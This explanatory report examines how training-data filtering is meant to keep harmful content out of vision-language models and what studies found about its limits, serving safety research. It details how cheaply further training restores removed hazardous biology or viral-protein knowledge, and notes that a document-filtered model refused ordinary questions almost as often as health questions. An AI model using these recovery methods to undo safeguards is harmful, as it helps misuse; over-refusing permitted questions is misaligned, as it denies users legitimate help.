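# Training-data filtering as a safety measure for vision-language models: what it prevents, where it fails and what must accompany it

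## What vision-language models learn from and how that data is filtered

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and scanned pages, and answer questions about pictures. VLMs learn mostly from image-text pairs, which are images with their captions or other accompanying text, usually from web pages. Developers collect millions or billions of these pairs, too many to check by hand, and some contain abuse, hatred or dangerous instructions.

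Training-data filtering means removing samples that a developer judges harmful before a model trains on them. The idea is that a model cannot reproduce what it never learned. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, OpenAI's account of how it prepared the data for its 2022 image generator, adds that a developer can always teach a model more later, but that making it forget is much harder.

Much of the published work on filtering image data concerns text-to-image models such as DALL·E 2, which produce images from text descriptions. These models are trained on the same kind of image-text pairs as VLMs but for a different purpose, so evidence from them applies to VLMs only by analogy.

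### The parts of a VLM and the data behind each

A typical VLM has three parts. The image encoder, a neural network, cuts an image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows. The connector, often only a layer or two, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted image and the user's question as one sequence and generates the answer one word or part of a word at a time.

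The image encoder and the language model are usually trained separately before they are combined. Many developers use an existing encoder, and for years the common choice was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together. Each produced a vector, and training raised the cosine similarity of the two vectors (a measure of how nearly they point the same way) when the image and caption belonged together and lowered it when they did not. The language model has already been trained on up to trillions of words of text.

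LLaVA, an open VLM that first appeared in 2023, for example, combines CLIP's image encoder with Vicuna, a chat model built on Meta's Llama. In the first stage of training, its makers trained only the connector between the two, using a set of captioned images. Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025) later filtered a version of this set containing 558,000 image-caption pairs in *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*. In the second stage, LLaVA's makers trained the connector and the language model together on instructions, each consisting of an image, a question about it and a good answer.

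Commercial developers train their models in more stages. Toibazar, Al-Badawi and colleagues (2025), in *Trust the Model*, list three as essential: visual alignment during pre-training, which ties images to words; supervised fine-tuning, or further training on example answers; and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer the model towards answers they prefer. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family describes a pre-training dataset of web documents, code, images, audio and video, and a later dataset of instructions, reinforcement-learning data and human preferences. Harmful material can enter at any of these stages, and filtering the data for one stage does not remove it from the others.

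Even if a developer cleaned LLaVA's 558,000 connector pairs perfectly, the model would still inherit an encoder trained on CLIP's 400 million pairs and a language model trained on whatever data its own developers used. If the encoder can already distinguish two kinds of weapon and the language model's training text covered both, a connector trained on harmless pictures may well still link images of each weapon to what the language model learned about it. This is because the connector learns a general mapping from images to words that isn't limited to the subjects in its training pairs.

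The largest developers are better placed. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one, and Google states the same of Gemini 3 Pro, so in principle each company could filter everything its model learned from. However, OpenAI's training data included text and images generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and Google's included output from the Gemini 3 family. This output can pass on what those models learned in their own training.

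### What a filter is supposed to prevent

"Harmful" covers several different things, and a filter that suits one may be useless for another.

One aim of filtering is to keep out hazardous knowledge, meaning facts that would help someone do serious damage, such as with a chemical or biological agent. In image-text data, this knowledge can appear in a labelled diagram or a photographed page as easily as in a caption. The system card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material among the content OpenAI's filters remove, along with child abuse, hateful content and violence.

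Another aim of filtering may be to keep a model from learning what gore or pornography looks like. This makes sense for an image generator, which will struggle to draw such images if it has never learned what they look like. The case is weaker for a VLM, which produces text. Anthropic's *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) notes that Claude could not generate abusive images because it had no image output. Filtering for this purpose also has a drawback, because a VLM that cannot recognise violence cannot help moderate it. LlavaGuard, one of the models that Kanjula and colleagues used to find harmful images, is a VLM and would be useless without that ability.

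False associations are harder to filter. A photograph of a poisonous mushroom is harmless, and so is the caption "edible mushroom", but the combination is dangerous. Classifiers that check images and captions separately would let the pair through. Some associations, such as stereotypes about who holds which job, consist of how often things occur together across many pairs, so only a check of the whole dataset can find them.

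Finally, a model may behave badly by insulting people or complying with requests it should refuse. Abusive captions can teach it an insulting tone, but its behaviour depends heavily on the instruction and preference data used in later training stages, so a clean set of web images is at best a partial remedy.

Some material must be removed regardless of what a model would learn from it. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to hold, and the best-known failure of a filter on image-text data involved it. LAION-5B is an open dataset of more than 5.8 billion image-text pairs from a public crawl of the web, and it contains links to the images rather than the images. LAION, the non-profit behind it, says it developed filters for illegal content and applied them before release. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on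 Child Abuse* reported known CSAM in the dataset, from sources that included mainstream social media. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reported that the Stanford researchers had identified more than 1,000 such images after checking only part of the files.

LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August, using lists of links and image fingerprints with the help of child-protection organisations. It removed 2,236 links (The Decoder, *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*), or about one in 2.6 million. But the Stanford researchers had already pointed out that an open dataset is hard to clean when no central body hosts the files. A new list also does not change the copies that people downloaded earlier.

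Those images entered LAION-5B because the crawler found them on the web, and nobody put them in the dataset to influence a model. In data poisoning, by contrast, somebody deliberately inserts or alters training samples to change what a model learns. Such an attacker has a reason to choose samples that look innocent, so a filter's record on accidental harm is little evidence of how it would do against a deliberate attempt.

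### The filtering pipeline, step by step

Pipelines differ, but a full one has most of the following steps. All of them are sample-level filters, which check each training sample without comparing it with others, except deduplication, which some developers run alongside the filters.

Filtering usually begins with matching images against known illegal files. Software computes a hash of each image, a short fingerprint of its contents, and looks for it in databases that child-protection organisations maintain. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the file. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes one used to find duplicates. It turns the image grey, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels, breaks the result into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, and keeps the 64 coarsest. One bit for each pattern records whether its value is above or below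 the median. Two images count as copies when only a few of their 64 bits differ.

Aubin and colleagues found false matches between unrelated pictures whose hashes differed by a single bit, such as a shoe and a memory card that both sat in the middle of a white background. It therefore helps to have people confirm the matches, as the Canadian Centre for Child Protection did where it could for the Stanford study. The main limitation of matching is that it finds only images somebody has already found and listed.

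Keyword filtering, which searches captions and web addresses for listed words or sites, takes little computation but is imprecise. A word that indicates abuse on one page may appear in a medical article on another, and many web captions barely describe their images. Lists of web domains work better when the goal is to exclude particular sources. Aubin and colleagues used this method to remove 2.42 million images from stock-photo providers, for rights reasons rather than safety.

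The next type of filter is an image classifier, a model that scores each picture for some category of harm. To build one for DALL·E 2, for example, OpenAI defined what counted as violent or sexual, collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples for each category, and trained a first classifier. The team then improved it in two ways. To reduce false alarms, it trained the classifier on human labels for images the classifier had flagged, most of which were harmless. To find harmful images the classifier missed, the team trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which harmful images they tended to overlook, searched the unlabelled collection for similar pictures, and had people label those as well.

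Caption classifiers do the same for text. Kanjula and colleagues used Toxic-BERT, a language model trained on a public collection of toxic online comments to detect threats, obscenity and attacks on identity. It takes the surrounding words into account, which a keyword list does not.

A VLM can then review the image and caption together. This is the only step listed with a fair chance of catching the mislabelled mushroom. Toibazar and colleagues built a small model for this, mainly to judge quality. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score 5,000 pairs from 1 to 10 and explain each score, checked the results by hand, and trained a much smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, to imitate them. The resulting model is small enough to run over large collections, but it also reproduces Gemini's standard for a good pair, including any mistakes that the checkers missed.

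All these classifiers produce scores. Developers set a threshold and remove pairs that score above it, or below it if the score measures quality. They normally drop the whole pair even when the problem is in only the image or only the text.

### Recall, false positives and the threshold

Recall and the false-positive rate measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of harmful samples it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless samples it removes.

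If 1% of the pairs in a dataset of one billion are harmful, the dataset contains 10 million harmful pairs and 990 million harmless ones. A filter with a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 1% would catch 9.4 million of the harmful pairs and miss 600,000. It would also remove 9.9 million harmless pairs, so just under half of the 19.3 million pairs it removed would be harmful.

In general, if *p* is the harmful share of the data, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then the harmful share of what the filter removes is

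*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The filter in the example reduces harmful pairs from one in 100 to about one in 1,600. Whether that is enough depends on the aim. If the aim is to keep a model from picking up a coarse tone through constant exposure, the reduction should help. If the aim is to keep it from learning a particular piece of hazardous knowledge, success depends on whether any of the 600,000 remaining harmful pairs, alone or together, contain that knowledge.

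The same filter is much less precise when harmful pairs are rarer. If 0.1% of the pairs are harmful and nothing else changes, it still removes almost 10 million harmless pairs but finds only 940,000 harmful ones, so more than nine in ten of its removals are mistakes. This is one reason developers look for known CSAM by matching files. A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would have flagged about 58 million harmless images in LAION-5B, whereas LAION eventually removed 2,236 links.

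Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row of the table below repeats the example above. The other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same filter at a looser and a stricter setting.

| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful pairs missed | Harmless pairs removed | Harmful share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes only clear cases | 80% | 0.1% | 2 million | 990,000 | 89% |
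| Worked example | 94% | 1% | 600,000 | 9.9 million | 49% |
| Removes anything doubtful | 99% | 5% | 100,000 | 49.5 million | 17% |

Going from the middle row to the last one removes another 500,000 harmful pairs, but also nearly 40 million more harmless ones. A developer with more data than it needs may readily accept that loss, but one that needs rare material, such as medical photographs that look a bit like gore, may not.

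A small change in the cut-off score can greatly change how much data is kept. Toibazar and colleagues scored 4,994 pairs from a web dataset, and 3,238 of them received a 7 or 8. Keeping only pairs that scored 9 or more would leave 19% of the sample, while lowering the cut-off to 7 would leave 84%. The team applied the stricter cut-off to another 20,000 pairs, then trained one captioning model on the 3,500 that passed and another on the full set. An AI judge preferred the captions from the model trained on less data in 59.4% of cases, but the researchers suspect that strict filtering also removes useful variety.

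For DALL·E 2, OpenAI chose to filter out anything doubtful. Its filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break the company's content policy. Captions with the word "woman" became 14% less frequent, compared with 6% for "man". A test model trained on the filtered data produced less explicit content when asked for it, but it also drew "a ceo" almost exclusively as a man, a much stronger skew than in a model trained on the unfiltered data. OpenAI attributes the imbalance to the web showing women in sexualised contexts more often, and says the classifiers may also have been biased.

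The company corrected for this by giving more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filter had removed most heavily. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half the cats but three quarters of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining images are cats, but counting each dog picture twice restores the balance. For the real dataset, a small classifier estimated how many times likelier each image was to come from the unfiltered collection than from the filtered one, and the company used that ratio as the image's weight. The gap between "man" and "woman" shrank to a percentage point or two. OpenAI also loosened the filters for its next model, which, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, provided more training data and reduced the bias against images of women.

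All of this assumes that the developer knows the filter's recall, which is hard to measure. Nobody knows how many harmful pairs a dataset of a billion contains, so developers estimate recall from a labelled test set, which may not resemble the real data. They could instead inspect a random sample of the pairs the filter let through, but in the worked example a sample of 10,000 would contain about six harmful pairs on average, too few to show much about what kinds of harm the filter misses.

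### Two filtered datasets

Kanjula and colleagues applied several of these steps to LLaVA's connector data. LlavaGuard classified the images under nine policy categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, weapons and drugs, and self-harm, with exceptions for educational or artistic uses. It flagged 7,600 images. Command R+, a language model from Cohere, then reviewed LlavaGuard's written output for each flagged image and confirmed 7,111. Toxic-BERT separately flagged 892 captions, using a confidence threshold of 80%. The researchers removed every pair on either list, a total of 7,531 after overlap, or 1.3% of the 558,000.

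If the two lists have 8,003 entries in total but only 7,531 different pairs, then 472 pairs were on both. A caption filter alone would have found 892 of the 7,531 pairs, about an eighth, while an image filter alone would have missed 420 pairs that had a toxic caption but an apparently acceptable image.

The study does not show how many of the 7,531 were harmful, because it left checking the filters' accuracy to future work. In a dataset of this size, a false-positive rate of 1% in LlavaGuard would produce about 5,500 wrong flags, most of the 7,600; a rate of 0.1% would produce about 550. Command R+'s second check could only take images off the list, so it may have reduced the false alarms but could not find anything LlavaGuard had missed. Kanjula and colleagues also did not retrain LLaVA on the cleaned set, so the study gives no evidence on whether the resulting model behaves any better.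 There is reason to expect a modest effect, since LLaVA's encoder and language model come from elsewhere.

Aubin and colleagues at the company Jasper released MONET, a dataset for training text-to-image models, in 2026. They started with 2.9 billion image-text pairs, mostly from LAION and a similar collection, COYO, and kept 103.8 million. Safety filtering accounts for little of that reduction. The great majority of images were removed because they were too small or scored too low for visual appeal. After all sources were merged and a first round of duplicates was removed, 121.1 million images remained. The safety filters then removed 2.48 million of these, about 2%.

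More than half of these, 1.29 million, were removed because they were missing from the safer edition of Re-LAION. The other 1.19 million were removed by three detectors of sexual and similarly explicit images, two of them public and one internal. MONET removed an image if any of the three flagged it. If two detectors each catch 80% of harmful images and their errors are independent, together they catch 96%, because the second catches 80% of what the first misses. If each also wrongly flags 1% of harmless images, together they wrongly flag almost 2%. Real detectors tend to make mistakes on the same images, so the true gain is smaller.

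Aubin and colleagues report that one detector's borderline removals were mainly mild or harmless images, often nudes in paintings and sculpture, and that another detector rejected many images that were not clearly unsafe. To check what remained, the team searched the filtered pool for the 100 pictures most similar to a small set of explicit images, inspected them by hand and found nothing harmful. This is mildly reassuring about images that resemble the examples, but the check did not cover other kinds. The researchers acknowledge that the filters do not have perfect recall, and they recommend that anyone who deploys a model trained on MONET add classifiers for its output.

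They also trained two models with the same design, one on MONET and one on 103.8 million images drawn at random from the raw pool. The MONET model was clearly better at following descriptions and producing attractive images, but they did not compare the two on safety. Detectors for explicit imagery would not flag a labelled diagram of something dangerous, so MONET's filtering offers little protection against models learning hazardous knowledge.

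### What developers disclose about their own filters

Open datasets like these two come with published figures. The companies behind the most capable models disclose far less, though the EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this summary includes details about the removal of illegal content.

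In its September 2026 summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports training data of more than one billion images and more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). It says that its measures against illegal content "may include automated filtering, keyword-based rules, hash-matching, and model-based classifiers". These are close to the steps described above, but "may" leaves open which ones it used. For content that is harmful but legal, OpenAI usually says that it employs safety classifiers "to help prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content". That sentence appears in both *GPT-5.6 August Updates* and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, although the latter covers an image generator, for which the risks of a given picture are quite different.

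Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions filtering pornographic content, violent content and material that violates CSAM laws "on a case-by-case basis", and the company's public summary of July 2026 says that filtering "may involve" the same categories. Neither passage mentions hazardous knowledge. In May 2025, more than a year after it began selling models that read images, Anthropic reported that it was still setting up hash-matching for its training data with outside partners. It also reported that it had begun to run a general filter for explicit content over images from web crawls.

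The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project has found 80 of the European summaries and graded 64 of them from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. The top grades went to smaller, open projects such as Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus. The grades cover each summary as a whole and mainly consider the needs of copyright holders, so they don't measure how well anyone filters. The summaries from OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic's 2025 statement, don't give recall, a false-positive rate or a count of removed images. Without those figures, outsiders cannot repeat the worked example's calculation for any of these companies' models.

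## What filtering achieved in language and protein models

The number of samples a filter removes is a poor predictor of what a model will learn from the remaining data. To measure a filter's effect, researchers train two models of the same design from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and give both the same tests. The most thorough of these experiments used models that handle only text or protein sequences, and they provide the strongest evidence for filtering.

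In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. A small language model scored every document, and the team dropped those above a threshold. They tested medium-sized models on multiple-choice questions from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public benchmark of knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The effect was fairly modest, with accuracy falling from 33.7% without filtering to 30.8% with it. Guessing among four answers gives 25%, so filtering cut the model's lead over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject for filtering to remove. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly.

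The same team compared several classifiers by F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the harmful share of what a filter removes) and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, scored 0.96, and the small model scored 0.94. Yet a model trained on data filtered by both in two steps scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect the problem lies in the test set used to score the classifiers, which consisted of AI-written answers to exam questions and didn't look much like real training documents.

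### Removing documents about dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) obtained a much larger effect in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted to protect open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Someone who downloads a model can leave out the input and output filters that a developer could use when running it, but knowledge the model never learned stays missing until somebody teaches it to the model.

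The filter had two stages. First, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the target subject, and software searched every training document for those terms. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of them to need further checking. A classifier built on ModernBERT, a small model for analysing text, then checked the rest and removed those it classified as being on the subject. Because it processed less than a tenth of the data, the classifier used only 0.83% as much computation as training the language model itself.

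O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with 500 billion in a main phase and 50 billion in a final phase that had more science and instructional text. For one model they used the keyword list alone, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. For another they added the classifier in the final phase. It cleared 47% of the documents that the keyword list had flagged, which lowered the share removed to 4.96%. If the classifier was right, nearly half of the keyword list's removals in that phase were false positives. Even so, the researchers found no apparent loss of ability outside biology in either model.

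Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows, because the choices contain clues. Always picking the longest answer in WMDP's biology section would score 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and built a harder test in which the model rates each possible answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at chance on that test. The unfiltered model had scored about 50% on the standard biology questions, so this time there was some knowledge to remove.

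### How hard the knowledge is to restore

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training it takes to restore a capability that a safeguard removed. To measure it, researchers train the safeguarded model on the missing material until it performs as well as an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, and record the steps (updates to the model's parameters), tokens, computation or money this took. The result depends on which test they use to judge recovery. It is also an upper limit, since a more skilful attacker might need less.

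Earlier safeguards, added after training, usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and report substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times that of the best earlier methods. The test stopped at 10,000 steps, so it doesn't show how much training would overcome the filtering.

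Harmless further training can damage a safeguard too. The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful text. After further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more harmful knowledge than before. Companies routinely adapt open models to their own documents, and could remove a safeguard this way without meaning to.

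O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run several thousand at little extra cost. They think good data may be harder to get than compute. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than this relatively harmless substitute. It remains unknown how much data an attacker would need, and of what quality.

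In addition to filtering, the team tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents to include errors, then mixed the rewritten documents into the data for the final training phase. This failed to improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

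A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can use information it has never learned if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put them to models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Filtered models answered well when given the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did not, and adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gave it the same protection. The combination was also more resistant than filtering alone to prompts containing a series of worked examples. But no defence they tested, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied information.

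How serious this is depends on what the attacker already has. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help, so a model that only repeats it adds little. That is less reassuring if the model can find papers itself, or explain and combine material the user would not have understood.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents discards useful text and can still leave harmful fragments in the documents that remain. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens. The models they could train were small and had hardly any dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it without damaging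 the models' knowledge of biology.

They tested two methods. A language model normally learns by predicting each token and adjusting its parameters to reduce its error. With loss masking, the model still reads a flagged token as context but isn't trained to predict it. Token removal also masks the loss, but replaces the token with a placeholder so the model never reads it. Loss masking keeps sentences intact but lets the model learn a little about the flagged words from their surroundings. Token removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

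Filtering tokens harmed untargeted abilities less than filtering whole documents did. Rathi and Radford varied the amount removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens and found that, for the same loss of medical ability, token-filtered models kept more of their ability in biology. The difference was greatest in the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. A model of this size trained on token-filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

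The figure of 7,000 needs some caution because it appears to extend a trend line well below the smallest model trained. That model had 61 million parameters and, under the usual rule that training data grows in proportion to model size, would have used about 1/870 of the computation of the largest. The figure also measures how well a model predicts the same words that the filter kept it from learning to predict. Other tests, however, also suggest that filtering weakened medical knowledge. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their written answers to health questions were correct far less often, with one model describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

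Restoring the lost ability took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, a widely used unlearning method that alters a trained model. It took three times as many after loss masking and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The advantage for document filtering was much smaller than O'Brien and colleagues had found over their own comparison methods.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, independently repeated the medical experiment with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters and reported the absolute amount of training data needed to undo the filtering. At the largest size, a model trained with document filtering needed about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model trained with token filtering needed 230,000. Token filtering was again more durable, but little additional training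 was needed to undo either method.

They then added active suppression to document filtering. At regular intervals during pre-training, they took some of the medical documents that the filter had removed and adjusted the model to predict them worse. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times that of filtering alone, but that is still only 0.01% of the tokens used in pre-training. The suppression did little damage to general ability and somewhat more to biology.

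### Larger models and missed samples

In experiments so far, filtering has had more effect on larger models, despite the reasonable worry that they will need less evidence to work out what a filter removed. Rathi and Radford found this pattern, as did Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, when they withheld subjects such as cybersecurity and nuclear physics from models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

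Roland and colleagues suggest an explanation. A small model mostly learns general patterns of language, which it can pick up from any text, so losing the papers on one subject makes little difference. A larger model has already learned those patterns, and more of its progress on a subject comes from facts found only in texts about it. Filtering removes those texts, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as the models get larger.

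The trend may not continue indefinitely. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few samples a filter misses, which would make filtering less effective beyond some model size. Nobody has published a comparable experiment at the scale of the leading commercial models.

Missed samples matter even at small scale. In one test, Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabelled and let the filter treat all of it as harmless, giving a recall of about 50%. The resulting model lost very little of its ability on the subjects they were trying to remove, performing as well as an unfiltered model trained with 85% of the computation. They had more success with their own method, which trains a separate module of the network for each sensitive subject and then switches it off. Much of what the model learned from the unlabelled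 documents seems to have ended up in those modules as well.

Rathi and Radford tested a different kind of error by randomly flipping their classifier's labels. When the labels were good to begin with, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold partly compensated but also removed more harmless text, which hurt larger models less than small ones.

### Does a model need harmful data in order to refuse?

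Some researchers argue that filtering can make a model harder to control, because a model that was never trained on harmful material may not recognise it. The best evidence for this concerns toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, with 4chan's share ranging from 0 to 25%.

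The models became more toxic as that share grew. Li and colleagues then applied a technique that finds the directions in a model's internal activity associated with toxicity and pushes against them while the model generates text. With this correction, models trained on some forum text produced less toxic output than models trained on none, but beyond a certain point, adding more forum text made the output more toxic.

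Li and colleagues explain this result by how networks represent concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so concepts overlap. In a toy model, concepts that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others. If toxicity is rare, suppressing it also disturbs unrelated concepts, so the correction does more damage for less benefit. Consistent with this, simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the model whose training data included forum text. Li and colleagues consider the question of whether to filter toxic text settled, but one small model and one forum seem too little evidence for that.

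Rathi and Radford obtained a different result for medicine. They taught chat models trained on filtered or unfiltered data to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse other questions noticeably more often. Loss masking gave slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

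This last result is awkward for developers, since document filtering is the more common method. It also shows that a model is not easier to control just because it lacks knowledge. Rathi and Radford think their token-removal model had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to refuse a whole subject. But filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at finer distinctions, such as telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease, so a developer who wanted a model to discuss one and refuse the other might struggle.

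To reconcile the findings, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for *knowledge* because precise facts come from a small set of documents. They suggest it works poorly for *propensities*, such as rudeness or readiness to comply with harmful requests, because a model needs no particular facts to behave in those ways. They also tested another team's models, trained on data filtered for harmful content in general, and found that these did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered models.

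No experiment has yet tested the distinction directly, but it fits Rathi and Radford's account. Text on virology is full of terms that seldom appear elsewhere, so a developer can remove that vocabulary and still teach the model to refuse questions that use it. An insult can consist entirely of everyday words, and removing the vocabulary of insults would mean removing much of ordinary language.

### Protein models and the question of durability

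Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids in a chain from the others, much as a language model predicts words. Biologists use these models to estimate how mutations will affect a protein. The same ability could help someone make a virus more dangerous, so the developers of at least two open-weight biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left certain viral data out of training.

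In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, tested how well filtering works. They trained models of one design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Their strictest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins. Unlike anyone filtering web pages, they could use a public database that records which organism each protein comes from, so the experiment shows what filtering can do when the labels are about as good as they get.

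Filtering worked selectively. As models grew from the smallest size to the largest, those trained without viral proteins gained only 36% as much as unfiltered models in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The effect again grew with scale, but it was uneven across viral families. A single family, the retroviruses, accounted for more than three quarters of the largest model's measured loss in predicting viral sequences. For several other families, the change in mutation prediction was close to zero or too uncertain to judge.

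Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. The cost rose with size but stayed below $80 of computing time even for the largest model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, published by Scale Labs, also reports that further training can, in some cases, quickly recover knowledge excluded from existing biological models. It adds that a filtered model may already contain useful signals that a simple classifier can pick up.

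These results seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance* largely because the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with other safeguards and found that it did far better, while Maiwald and colleagues looked at the cost of undoing it and found that cost to be very low. They estimate that an attacker could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100, assuming the attacker already had suitable data and that a training run as long as the one in the original test would be enough. Measured in tokens, the largest protein model was harder to restore than the *Deep Ignorance* model, taking roughly a billion tokens compared with the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

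| Experiment | Largest model | Test of recovery | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, text | Questions about hazardous biology | Resisted up to 300 million tokens, where the test ended |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion, text | Predicting medical papers | 1.5 times (documents) or 13 times (token removal) as much as after unlearning |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion, text | Predicting medical papers | 100,000 tokens (documents) or 230,000 (tokens) |
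| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion, proteins | Predicting viral proteins and the effects of their mutations | Less than $80 of computing time |

The gap between 100,000 tokens and 300 million probably has two main causes. The first is that the experiments used different tests. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes little training text, whereas answering a question about a particular virus requires a particular fact. The second is how much the unfiltered models had learned. Glarou and Jaggi's largest models were pre-trained on about 20 billion tokens and O'Brien and colleagues' on 550 billion, so a filtered model in the second experiment had much more to learn to match its unfiltered counterpart. Maiwald and colleagues observed something similar among their own models. The larger ones improved faster with each step of further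 training, but they had fallen so much further behind that they needed more steps overall.

The choice of unit also matters. As a share of pre-training, the further training needed to recover fell as models grew in Rathi and Radford's experiments but rose in Maiwald and colleagues'. The two shares don't measure quite the same thing, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pre-training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

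If computing time is this cheap, the durability of filtering in practice depends mostly on how hard the missing data is to obtain. An attacker can download protein sequences from public databases. Expert material on causing harm is scarcer, and finding, judging and organising it may require specialists. This suggests that filtering gives more protection when knowledge is rare and scattered than when someone has already collected it.

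### What may not carry over to vision-language models

All of these experiments took place under conditions that favour filtering. Medicine and virology have distinctive vocabularies, and viruses have an official classification. O'Brien and colleagues could clear nine documents in ten with a keyword search. Most photographs contain no words to search for, so a classifier has to judge every image. Many visual categories also have unclear boundaries. A picture of a wounded soldier may be journalism, medical training or a celebration of violence, and the image alone may not show which. Labels for such images will contain more errors than labels for viral proteins, and the experiments with missing and flipped labels suggest that such errors substantially weaken filtering.

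Violent and hateful images may also resemble toxic language more than virology text. If the distinction between knowledge and propensities is right, removing them may do little to make a VLM less likely to write hateful text. The case for filtering is stronger for images that carry specific facts, such as labelled diagrams. Even for these, none of the studies tested an equivalent of the most precise text method, in which Rathi and Radford could delete a word and keep the rest of the sentence. That equivalent would blank out part of an image and keep the rest.

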